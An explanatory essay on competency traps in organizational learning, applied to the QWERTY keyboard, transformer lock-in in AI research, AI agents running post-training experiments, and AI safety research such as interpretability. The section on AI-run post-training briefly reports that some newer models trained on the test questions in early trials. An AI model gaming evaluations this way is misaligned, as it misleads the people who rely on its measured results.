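# The competency trap in organizational learning, applied to AI research

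## What a competency trap is and how to recognize one

A competency trap occurs when an organization becomes so practised at an inferior way of working that a better one, which it has hardly tried, looks worse. The term comes from sociology and management research on organizational learning, which studies how firms, armies, laboratories and public agencies change what they do in response to experience. Levitt and March (1988) described the idea in a few paragraphs of their review article, *Organizational Learning*, and later researchers built models of it.

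People now make claims of this kind about artificial intelligence. They say that AI research has locked itself into one approach, that work on AI safety has settled on inferior methods, and that organizations resist AI because they are good at working without it. Such claims are easy to make, since almost every established practice has a critic who prefers an alternative. Telling a trap from a sensible preference requires looking more closely at the mechanism.

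### Learning at two levels

Levitt and March's account of organizational learning starts from routines, by which they mean any repeatable ways of working, including technologies, strategies and shared beliefs as well as written procedures. Routines outlast the people who carry them out. An organization usually matches the situation to a routine it already has rather than calculating what to do next. It adjusts its routines bit by bit, depending on whether results met its targets.

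This learning happens at two levels at once. In Levitt and March's example, an organization learns which software systems to use while its staff get better at the ones they are using. When one system gives better results than another, the difference may therefore reflect how well each system could perform in practised hands (its potential) or how practised the staff currently are with each. The results alone cannot separate the two. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, give the example of a person who learns whether to think like an economist while learning how to think like one. They add that learning at one level substitutes for learning at the other. For example, a team that keeps refining its present technology feels less need to look for a better one.

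The classic evidence that practice pays comes from aircraft factories. Studies from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the direct labour cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them, roughly according to the formula

C_n = C_1 n^(-a)

Here n is the number of airframes built so far, C_1 is the direct labour cost of the first one, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a is a positive constant that sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(-a), which is a reduction of about 20% when a = 0.32. Levitt and March report that the curve fits many products, firms and countries reasonably well, though the rate varies considerably between industries and over time.

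Because n counts experience with one routine, a factory that changes to a new design starts near the beginning of a new curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the new design needs half the labour of the old one after the same number of units, and that a is 0.32 for both. A factory that has already built 1,000 units of the old design would have to build about 115 of the new one before it cost no more per unit. Until then, the factory's accounts would show the old design as cheaper.

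This sort of specialization is usually good. If the routine an organization practises most is also the one with the highest potential, practice makes the organization better at it and gives it more reason to keep choosing it. A competency trap occurs when the same process favours an inferior routine. Good results with that routine lead the organization to use it more, so experience with the superior one remains, in Levitt and March's words, "inadequate to make it rewarding to use". They think the danger is greatest where newer routines are better than older ones, as in a technology that is still developing, because the organization encounters the improvements only after it has become skilled at the older routines.

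### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A laboratory has an old routine with a potential of 60, meaning that with full skill it would yield 60 units of useful output per period. The lab's skill at it is 0.9, so it gets 54. A new routine has a potential of 100, but the lab's skill at it is only 0.4, so it would get 40. Each period of use closes 20% of the remaining gap to full skill, and skill at an unused routine stays where it is. (This is a simpler rule than the aircraft curve, and it has a ceiling.)

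| Period | Output if the lab stays | Output if the lab switches | Running lead of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 40.0 | −14.0 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 52.0 | −17.2 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 61.6 | −11.8 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 69.3 | +0.6 |
| Total | 222.3 | 222.9 | |

A lab that chooses by current results compares the old routine's 54 with the new one's 40 and never switches. If it tries the new routine for only one period, practice lifts the result to 52, which is still below 54, so the lab goes back, now with evidence that the new routine is worse. Two periods of practice lift the result to 61.6, more than the old routine could yield even with perfect skill, and the lab keeps the new one. Over four periods the totals are almost equal, at 222.9 for switching and 222.3 for keeping the old routine. The gain from switching comes almost entirely after that, as the new routine climbs towards 100 and the old one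 towards 60.

Levitt and March say that the odds of a competency trap depend on the difference in potential between the routines and the speed of learning within the new one. The example shows both effects. If the new routine had a potential of 140, it would start at 56 and immediately outperform the old one, though only narrowly. Two periods later, the old routine would already have reached 56.2, and the new one would have fallen short. If the new routine's potential were 100 again, but each period of use closed 50% of the gap, one trial would raise it to 70, and even an impatient lab would keep it.

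Speed in choosing among routines has the opposite effect. Levitt and March warn that fast learning among alternatives raises the risk of specializing in the wrong one. In the lab example, the manager who decides after one period goes back, while the manager who takes two periods to decide stays. Their warning rests on a 1985 model by Herriott, Levinthal and March. March (1991) explains the model's main result in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Growing skill at an inferior activity can crowd out better activities that the organization barely knows. Slower learners sample more of the options and develop their skills more evenly. Similarly, in a more recent model, *Cautious Exploitation*, organizations that revise their beliefs slowly do well both at discovering good alternatives and at persisting with them, even if they mostly use whatever they currently think best.

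More foresight would not fully solve the lab's problem. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, class competency traps with cases in which the passage of time obscures the link between an action and its outcome. But Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, showed that even a rational learner who looks ahead and optimally balances trying new options against using old ones comes to prefer options that start high and decline over options that start low and improve, when the two have the same expected value. They trace this bias to an asymmetry in how learners correct their errors. A learner who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates an option drops it and so doesn't discover the mistake. Because the comparison holds expected value equal, it establishes that the bias exists but not how much value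 learners lose to it.

### Why exploitation drives out exploration

Most later work uses the terms exploitation and exploration from March's 1991 paper. Exploitation is using and refining what an organization already knows, and exploration is searching for and trying what it does not yet know. An organization needs both and has to divide its money and attention between them.

Levinthal and March argue that exploitation has the advantage over exploration because its returns are more certain and arrive sooner and closer to the people who did the work. An experiment with a new procedure will probably give worse results in the short run, and if it succeeds, other organizations can copy it while the one that ran it bears the cost. Managers who often change jobs have little reason to wait for distant returns. Each gain in skill at the present activity also increases the output lost by trying another.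 In the invented lab, the first trial period reduces output by 14 units at the outset (54 minus 40) and by 20 once the old routine has reached its ceiling.

Levinthal and March call the result the success trap, which they treat as the same thing as the competency trap. They name two things that can break it. One is a rapid rise in aspirations. If the lab set itself a target of 70, the old routine would fail every period however well the staff performed it, and those failures would prompt the lab to search for alternatives. The other is false feedback about the value of exploration. People who overestimate the value of experiments will run more of them, and occasionally one will succeed.

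The opposite pattern is the failure trap, in which an organization takes up one new idea after another and drops each before it has practiced it enough for it to work. This happens because most new ideas are bad, and even the good ones perform poorly at first, since their return depends on experience. Aspirations also fall more slowly than they rise, so disappointment persists. A lab that tried each new routine for only one period would get 40 each time, even if every routine had a potential of 100. An exceptionally good alternative can end the cycle. So can lowering aspirations fairly quickly, which may happen when all the organizations in a field have had similar failures.

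More experimenting helps an organization in a competency trap but harms one in a failure trap, which needs to stick with an approach. A critic who complains only that a field neglects good new ideas hasn't identified which trap the field is in.

### Four checks and four rival explanations

Levitt and March did not write a diagnostic test, but their account has four parts that one can check separately in any given case.

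1. A named alternative has higher potential. A feeling that there must be something better does not count.
2. Results improve with practice. Where a newcomer does as well as a veteran, no trap can form.
3. Choices follow current results. The organization, or whoever funds it, picks what is working best now.
4. The alternative has had too little practice for a fair comparison.

Potential is the hardest to judge, because the trap prevents the practice that would reveal it. Sometimes the evidence exists in another organization that stuck with the alternative for longer. The rate of improvement may also give an earlier sign. In the worked example, when the new routine reaches 54, level with the old one, another period of practice adds 9.2 to the new routine and 1.2 to the old. So if two routines give equal results and people learn both at about the same rate, the one still improving faster probably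 has the higher potential.

A case can show all four signs of a competency trap and still have another cause. The simplest is that the alternative gets poor results because it is worse than the incumbent. This should be the default assumption, because most new ideas are bad.

Switching costs are another. New equipment, retraining and lost compatibility with partners can make staying the right decision even for an organization that knows the alternative has more potential. A one-off cost of 10 would wipe out the invented lab's gain over four periods, but not over five, when the lead reaches 18.5. A lab that stayed after doing this calculation would be staying because of its short horizon, rather than because it misjudged the new routine. Real cases involve both switching costs and gaps in skill. Levinthal and March cite Ford, which drove down the cost of its Model T and then had to shut the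 factory for a considerable time, both to retool for the Model A and to learn how to make it.

An organization may also reject a better alternative because of its members' motives. An established firm may hold back a better product to avoid making its own obsolete, an explanation common among economists, which Levinthal and March distinguish from theirs. Managers associated with a success also rise to positions of power, where they tend to remain after the success has faded. In both situations, someone inside may know that the alternative is better. A long and fair trial of the alternative helps distinguish these situations from a trap. Good results should persuade an organization that only lacked practice to switch, so if it still refuses, the cause is more likely to be money or power.

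### The typewriter keyboard

Levitt and March thought that whole industries and societies could fall into competency traps, and gave the gasoline engine and the standard typewriter keyboard as examples. Scholars have argued about the keyboard for forty years, so it is a good first case for testing the checks.

The economic historian David (1985) makes the case for a trap in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The inventor Christopher Latham Sholes first arranged his typewriter's keys alphabetically, then rearranged them so that the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than 5,000 of these typewriters, and rival makers were soon selling a layout that David considered more sensible. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was standardizing on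 QWERTY.

David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was developed by its pioneers on Remington's layout. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices owned, and offices wanted the one that most typists knew, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap while retraining a typist remained expensive, so other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that competition had settled on "the wrong system".

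For that last step David needed a better keyboard, and he used the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with a colleague in the 1930s. The US Navy retrained a group of typists on it during the 1940s. The reported gain in output was about 74% (Library of Congress, 2023), and David cited the Navy's finding that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

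In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They retold the argument for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which examines the Navy report in detail. Dvorak, then a naval officer, ran the Navy's experiment and owned the patent on his keyboard. Fourteen typists trained on Dvorak for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, retrained on QWERTY, gained only 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This raised the QWERTY typists' starting speed and lowered their final speed. The change to the starting speed alone cut their measured gain by almost half.

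A better test followed in 1956, when the government was considering a change of keyboard and commissioned a study from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak and took well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. Strong then continued their training while also giving extra training to ten QWERTY typists of matched skill. The QWERTY group improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY.

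Strong's second phase comes close to testing for the sign of potential described above. The two groups typed at the same speed, though the Dvorak group had far less practice on its layout. If Dvorak had much higher potential, that group should have pulled ahead, but it fell behind. The study had only twenty typists, and the inference assumes that people learn both layouts at about the same rate, but this is much stronger evidence than the Navy's. Other studies suggest small differences at most. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY, but there was no control group given extra QWERTY training, which by itself tends to raise speeds.

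Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also argue that the layout was no accident. On Sholes's early machine, typebars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession, so letters that seldom occur together needed to be on neighbouring typebars. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would use adjacent typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY was not a blunder in 1873, but it has little bearing on which layout suits a machine without typebars. Their evidence on that question is more mixed. They report one analysis of finger movement that puts Dvorak slightly ahead, and their own count in favour of QWERTY covers only ten letter pairs and five triples.

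Some arguments on both sides are weaker than they look. The Reason article points out that the Navy's figures imply a return of some 2,200% a year, which no employer with a large typing pool would turn down. David had argued in 1985, though, that a firm that pays to retrain its typists may lose them, and their new skills, to another employer. The article also notes that computers made it almost free to change a keyboard's layout and that few people bothered. But computers removed only the hardware cost, and users still had the typing skills they had learned on the old layout, which are what a competency trap depends on.

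The QWERTY keyboard meets three of the four checks. Typing speed plainly depends on practice. Typists and offices chose keyboards based on present conditions, though mostly on what everyone else was using. Dvorak's layout has had far less use than QWERTY. But nobody has established that Dvorak's layout has a substantially higher potential, which is the remaining check, so the keyboard is not a demonstrated competency trap. In a later reply to his critics, David acknowledged that judging the economic significance of such cases involves difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise. His account of how the standard took hold does not depend on the answer. Typists and machines that have adapted to each other produce lock-in, a state in which earlier choices make a market hard to change, and this would keep a good layout in place as firmly as a bad one.

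## Is AI research locked into one approach?

Nearly every major AI system uses the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Llion Jones, one of its inventors, now thinks the field depends on it too heavily. According to VentureBeat, he told the TED AI conference that AI research almost certainly exploits too much and explores too little, so it settles for mediocre solutions and misses better ones. He has cut back sharply on transformer work and is looking for "the next big thing" at Sakana AI, the Tokyo company he co-founded.

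Jones bases the warning on what happened just before 2017. The leading language models then were recurrent neural networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. Researchers kept adjusting them for small gains, but that work seemed irrelevant once transformers arrived. Jones asked how much time researchers would have spent on it if they had known what was coming. He worries that people are now making the same kind of small adjustments to the transformer.

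Some of the work on recurrent networks remained useful because it produced attention, the main part of the transformer. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) recounts that researchers developed attention to improve recurrent networks and only later found that it worked without them.

Jones comes close to describing a competency trap, though he doesn't use the term, when he says that the power of current technology "stopped us from looking for better". But most of his explanation concerns pressure. Investors want returns, researchers race three or four other groups with the same idea, and highly paid recruits feel they must prove their worth quickly. Such pressure can narrow research even if everyone judges the alternatives correctly.

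### Skill, benchmarks and hardware

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe something nearer to a competency trap. Researchers have put enormous amounts of time into software for neural networks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and have built up skills and intuitions about making the networks work. Anyone who tries a different approach has poorer tools, fewer ideas about what to adjust and less chance of a rewarding result. Each decision to exploit the familiar approach also makes it easier to exploit the next time. They call this path dependency and speak of switching costs, but much of the difficulty they describe is a lack of practice with the alternatives.

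In image recognition, transformers displaced an older design, the convolutional network. Some of their success came from engineering improvements that suit many kinds of network. When researchers added some of these improvements to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive again on large image datasets. The earlier comparison was therefore unfair, because it partly measured how much work had gone into each design. But the convolutional networks only caught up, so the example does not yet show a competency trap, which would require the neglected design to be better.

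Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also narrow research. A new approach that scores below a proven one looks like a failure, even if it is improving faster. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and concludes that commercial and competitive pressures often put top scores ahead of wider concerns. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) warns that benchmarks and particular types of model can reinforce each other.

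Benchmarks sometimes favor new methods over established ones. Researchers have reasons to publish new methods but few reasons to tune the old ones they compare them with, so a new method run with a lot of computing power can look better than it is. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. Apart from gains due to increased computing power, that field made very little progress in over a decade. Benchmarks encourage researchers to choose methods by their current results, which is one condition of a competency trap, but they do not create the trap by themselves.

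Hardware can keep a field on one approach even when researchers are equally skilled at the alternatives. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips. Spiking neural networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, are a likely example of an idea that lost. They use much less energy than ordinary networks, and researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but standard hardware runs them badly, and more practice would not fix that. Until someone builds suitable chips at scale, a lab that avoids spiking networks may be making the right choice.

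Fishman and Hancox-Li give good reasons not to unite around one architecture, even if the transformer were the best one. Scientists often confirm a result by reaching it through several methods, which becomes harder if machine learning offers them only one. Groups of varied models can also outperform groups of similar ones. But a shared architecture does let researchers read papers from other specialities and borrow their techniques.

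### The search for a better alternative

AI researchers clearly get better results from their current approach with practice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Labs also have strong reasons to choose approaches by their current results. It is difficult to check whether a specific alternative has higher potential.

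Several alternative approaches now have funding. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article published in Transformer, describes companies that reject some part of the current method for building large language models.

| Company and founder | Approach | Funding raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Predict abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels | Over $1 billion | A related model from Meta let a robot move objects it had not seen before |
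| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Generate interactive simulations of the world | $1 billion | Convincing scenes with unreliable physics |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learn by trial and error, without human data | Over $1 billion | No product; Silver's earlier AlphaZero beat the leading chess program |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Combine language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, light and flexible sheet, modelled on a butterfly wing |

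None of these results shows an advantage over language models at general tasks. The butterfly-wing design is the most direct comparison, and the journalist and her editor got something similar by asking Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model. AlphaZero is better evidence of potential, since it surpassed specialized programs without studying human games. But much of the work people want from AI lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a chess game.

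Researchers have also had very different amounts of practice with the alternatives. The head of Odyssey, another company building world models, calls today's versions "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", after OpenAI's language model of 2019. World models need first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to collect than text. Too little practice is a plausible explanation for their weak results. It is a less convincing explanation for symbolic AI, which encodes knowledge as explicit rules and dominated the field in the 1970s. Neural networks were neglected then, but they still became the dominant approach. Trial-and-error learning had years of support at DeepMind before language models overtook it, and companies still use it as part of training those models.

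Small trials may not show whether a new approach is better. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little or not at all in small training runs but increasingly in larger ones. In its invented example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 computing operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested the design only at the smaller size might well drop it. This is the same mistake as judging a new routine after one period of practice, except that the trial has too little computing power rather than too little practice.

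The funding weakens Jones's claim somewhat. Investors have given over $1 billion to a company with no product and a similar sum to one with no plans for revenue. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. The field is still exploring alternatives, though exploration may be too small a share of the total, as Jones argues.

### Does scaling's success answer the charge?

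The simplest reply to Jones is that the current approach still works. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of how well its models do this. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which amounts to

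L = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p_1 is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p_2 to the correct second token, and so on up to N, the number of tokens in the test. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

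The recent part of the curve is the steepest. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The shape of the curve is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from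 two years of research arrived together when it solved the problem.

AI research could be in a competency trap even if the whole acceleration is real. In the invented lab, output under the old routine also rose every period, and the lab was still worse off for keeping it. A falling loss curve shows that today's transformers are better than earlier ones, but not what the same money and effort would have achieved on other approaches.

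The figures count against one version of the charge, that transformers have nearly reached their limit. VentureBeat's report of Jones's talk mentioned mounting evidence of diminishing returns from larger models. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining did improve little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then it improved rapidly. Anyone who had taken the slow period as a sign that transformers had reached their limit would have underestimated them, and the higher their true potential, the better an alternative has to be.

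Labs also changed course during the flat stretch, keeping the transformer but finding a new way to improve it. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step before answering. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not capture these gains because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers.

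Another reply accepts that a better method may exist but denies that the delay in finding it would matter much. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. The big labs now have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. The post also estimates the wait for a breakthrough as large as the transformer, using the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. After nine years of transformers, this gives a 25% chance within three years and 50% within nine. This forecast is based on only one past interval, which is very weak evidence.

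The post concedes that labs won't risk new approaches while scaling works, which is the success trap. The disagreement is about how much harm the trap does. The post predicts that if scaling stalled, labs would spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already have. This assumes that somebody has developed the right proposal far enough for a short trial to show that it works. Computing power would help, but it would not supply the missing video data for world models or the experience that researchers lack. Trying many ideas briefly is also how organizations fall into a failure trap.

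The history that Jones uses as a warning supports a third reply. Transformers replaced recurrent networks despite researchers' years of accumulated skill with the older design, so a large enough advantage can overcome a competency trap. Competition between organizations helped. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it and turn it into a successful product, and Google had to catch up. However, the example is biased because it shows what happens to an alternative that wins quickly, like the invented routine with a potential of 140. If a design needed years of work to overtake the transformer and nobody did that work, there would be no such record of it.

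AI research is locked in to some degree by its tools, chips and researchers' skills. No one has yet shown that an alternative has higher potential, so it remains unproven whether this lock-in is also a competency trap.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now carry out part of AI research, and they could in principle try many more approaches than people have time for. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do so in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The researchers analysed 1,338 attempts by AI agents across seven benchmarks and four base models. Each attempt had ten hours on one processor.

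They separated an agent's strategy from its execution. Strategy means the training algorithm, the source of data and the sequence of stages, while execution covers everything else, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings. The distance between an agent's score and the best possible score then splits into two parts:

V* − V = (V* − V*(s)) + (V*(s) − V)

V is the score the agent reached, V*(s) is the best score its strategy s could give (the strategy's potential), and V* is the best score any strategy could give. Better execution narrows the gap between V and V*(s), but only a change of strategy can narrow the gap between V*(s) and V*.

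The agents carried out their strategies well but rarely changed them, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's weights to imitate example answers (full supervised fine-tuning), whereas Codex CLI usually adjusted only a small number of parameters. Even on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases.

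Lim and colleagues then tried to help Claude Code by giving it a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose problems. The table shows average scores over three runs on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The last column, which also covers AIME, shows what share of the gap between the raw model and its developer's post-trained version each agent closed.

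| Model or agent | GSM8K | HumanEval | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 | 43.4 | 13.4 | 23.5% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 47.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 64.7 | 32.0 | 48.6% |
| The same with added help | 77.3 | 62.8 | 75.1% |
| Developer's own version | 88.7 | 66.5 | 100% |

The second agent's help improved the main agent's execution but did not change its strategy. The main agent accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming tasks, the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the main agent wrote a script for it but never ran the script. More computation did not change this pattern either. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget.

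Human advice before training changed which strategy an agent settled on, but the agent still stuck to that strategy. Telling the agent to switch partway through a run worked better. The researchers copied a partly finished run, told the agent in the copy to adopt a particular alternative, and compared its results with what the original agent had done on its own with the same remaining budget. The redirected agent did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

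This resembles a competency trap, but the cause looks different because the agents chose their approach before they had any results. They also persisted when results were terrible, whereas in Levinthal and March's account, repeatedly missing a target prompts an organization to search for alternatives. The agents' defaults may come from the methods most common in their training data, which would mean they carry over human researchers' habits, but the study did not test this.

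The comparison of redirected runs also used only one run per benchmark, and the researchers picked the alternative. The main experiments used Opus 4.6 because newer models, including Fable 5, gave erratic results or trained on the test questions in early trials. So the study found a failing in somewhat older agents, and newer ones may behave differently.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) considers AI and lock-in across the sciences. He compares science to an algorithm that always takes the nearest downhill path and can therefore end up in a shallow valley. If AI mainly speeds up work within existing frameworks, it makes those frameworks more productive and harder to leave. Mabrok says that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science does this, but he gives no count.

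He also gives two reasons for hope. AI systems train on text that includes abandoned theories nobody has connected to current problems, and they have no careers to protect or years of specialized study to discard. Lim and colleagues' results count against the second reason, because their agents had no careers either and still kept to their defaults.

The invented lab shows how AI could either discourage or encourage switching. If AI doubled output under both routines, the first-period loss from switching would also double, from 14 units to 28, and a lab that chose by current results would have more reason to keep its current routine. If AI instead sped up learning enough, a single trial would reveal the better routine. The redirected runs suggest that AI can make such trials quick, since agents told to switch came out ahead within the original time limit, although a person had to decide that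 they should switch.

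## Has AI safety work settled on inferior methods?

No published work appears to apply the term "competency trap" to AI safety. The nearest use is in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which warns that companies could fall into one if they write down too many of their existing practices for AI coding agents to follow. Applying the idea to safety work is therefore an inference from the theory, supported by critics who describe similar patterns in other words. It has to cover two rather different activities, researchers choosing which ideas to develop and companies choosing how to test their models.

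### How fast learning can leave a group ignorant

March's 1991 paper includes a simulation of how an organization's shared beliefs form. It shows another way for a group to settle on something inferior, though it does not directly model a competency trap because its members don't practise anything. Reality consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organization's official beliefs, called its code, start at 0 for every fact.

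In each period the members learn from the code. Wherever it holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's view with probability p_1. March calls this socialization. Meanwhile the code learns from whichever members are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes with probability

1 − (1 − p_2)^k

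Here p_2 sets how readily the code learns, and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with it minus the number who agree. Eventually everyone shares the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. March estimated the results from 80 runs.

Slow socialization left the organization knowing more at the end, especially when the code itself learned quickly. The code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast socialization removes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code is wrong about a fact and that 10 of the 14 better-informed members disagree with it. If p_2 is 0.1, then k is 6 and the code has a 47% chance of correcting itself. If it fails to, and members learn slowly (p_1 = 0.1), about nine of the ten still disagree in the next period, which gives the code a 34% chance. If they learn quickly (p_1 = 0.9), only about one still disagrees,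 and the mistake has become the majority view. (This assumes that the same 14 people remain the better-informed ones.)

Members still have good reason to learn fast, because the code is more accurate than the average member. March also mixed fast and slow learners, and the mixed groups ended up knowing more than uniform groups with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, while the fast learners got most of the benefit. Newcomers can also maintain variety, although they know less than the people they replace.

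### A closed research community

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community where something like fast socialization could easily happen. Young researchers train in programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, fund much of the field. Many researchers publish on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first win the trust of existing members. The article argues that, as a result, research gathers in a few clusters, and it reports that language researchers complain about newcomers reinventing existing methods.

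The community has reasons for working this way. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, and federal agencies are still reluctant to fund it. Universities struggle to pay for experiments on the largest models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Other reasons are less flattering. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger reported that researchers outside academia told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

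It's unclear how well March's model fits AI safety research. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, so the field has plenty of newcomers. They would add variety only if they didn't quickly adopt their mentors' views during training, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The simulated code also learns only from members who really are better informed, an advantage no research community has. Safety researchers are preparing for AI systems that don't exist yet, so they can't check who is right about them and may follow money or reputation instead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes this criticism of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what an AI model computes. The publication Transformer quotes him calling the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and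 associated grantmakers.

### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and they began with its neurons, the units that each compute a number from their inputs. Some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time will reveal little, and researchers must first separate the concepts.

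For this they used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model this way. The method spread to larger models and into products. The interpretability company Goodfire offered a public tool for steering Meta's Llama 3, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and retired it in February 2026. That June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still presented a new variety of autoencoder.

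In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition, the field's starting point. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost none of the last-layer neurons made sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for examining it. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later design improvements but the same size and training data. For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

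Two further studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and others at Goodfire (2026), where Cammarata also works, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

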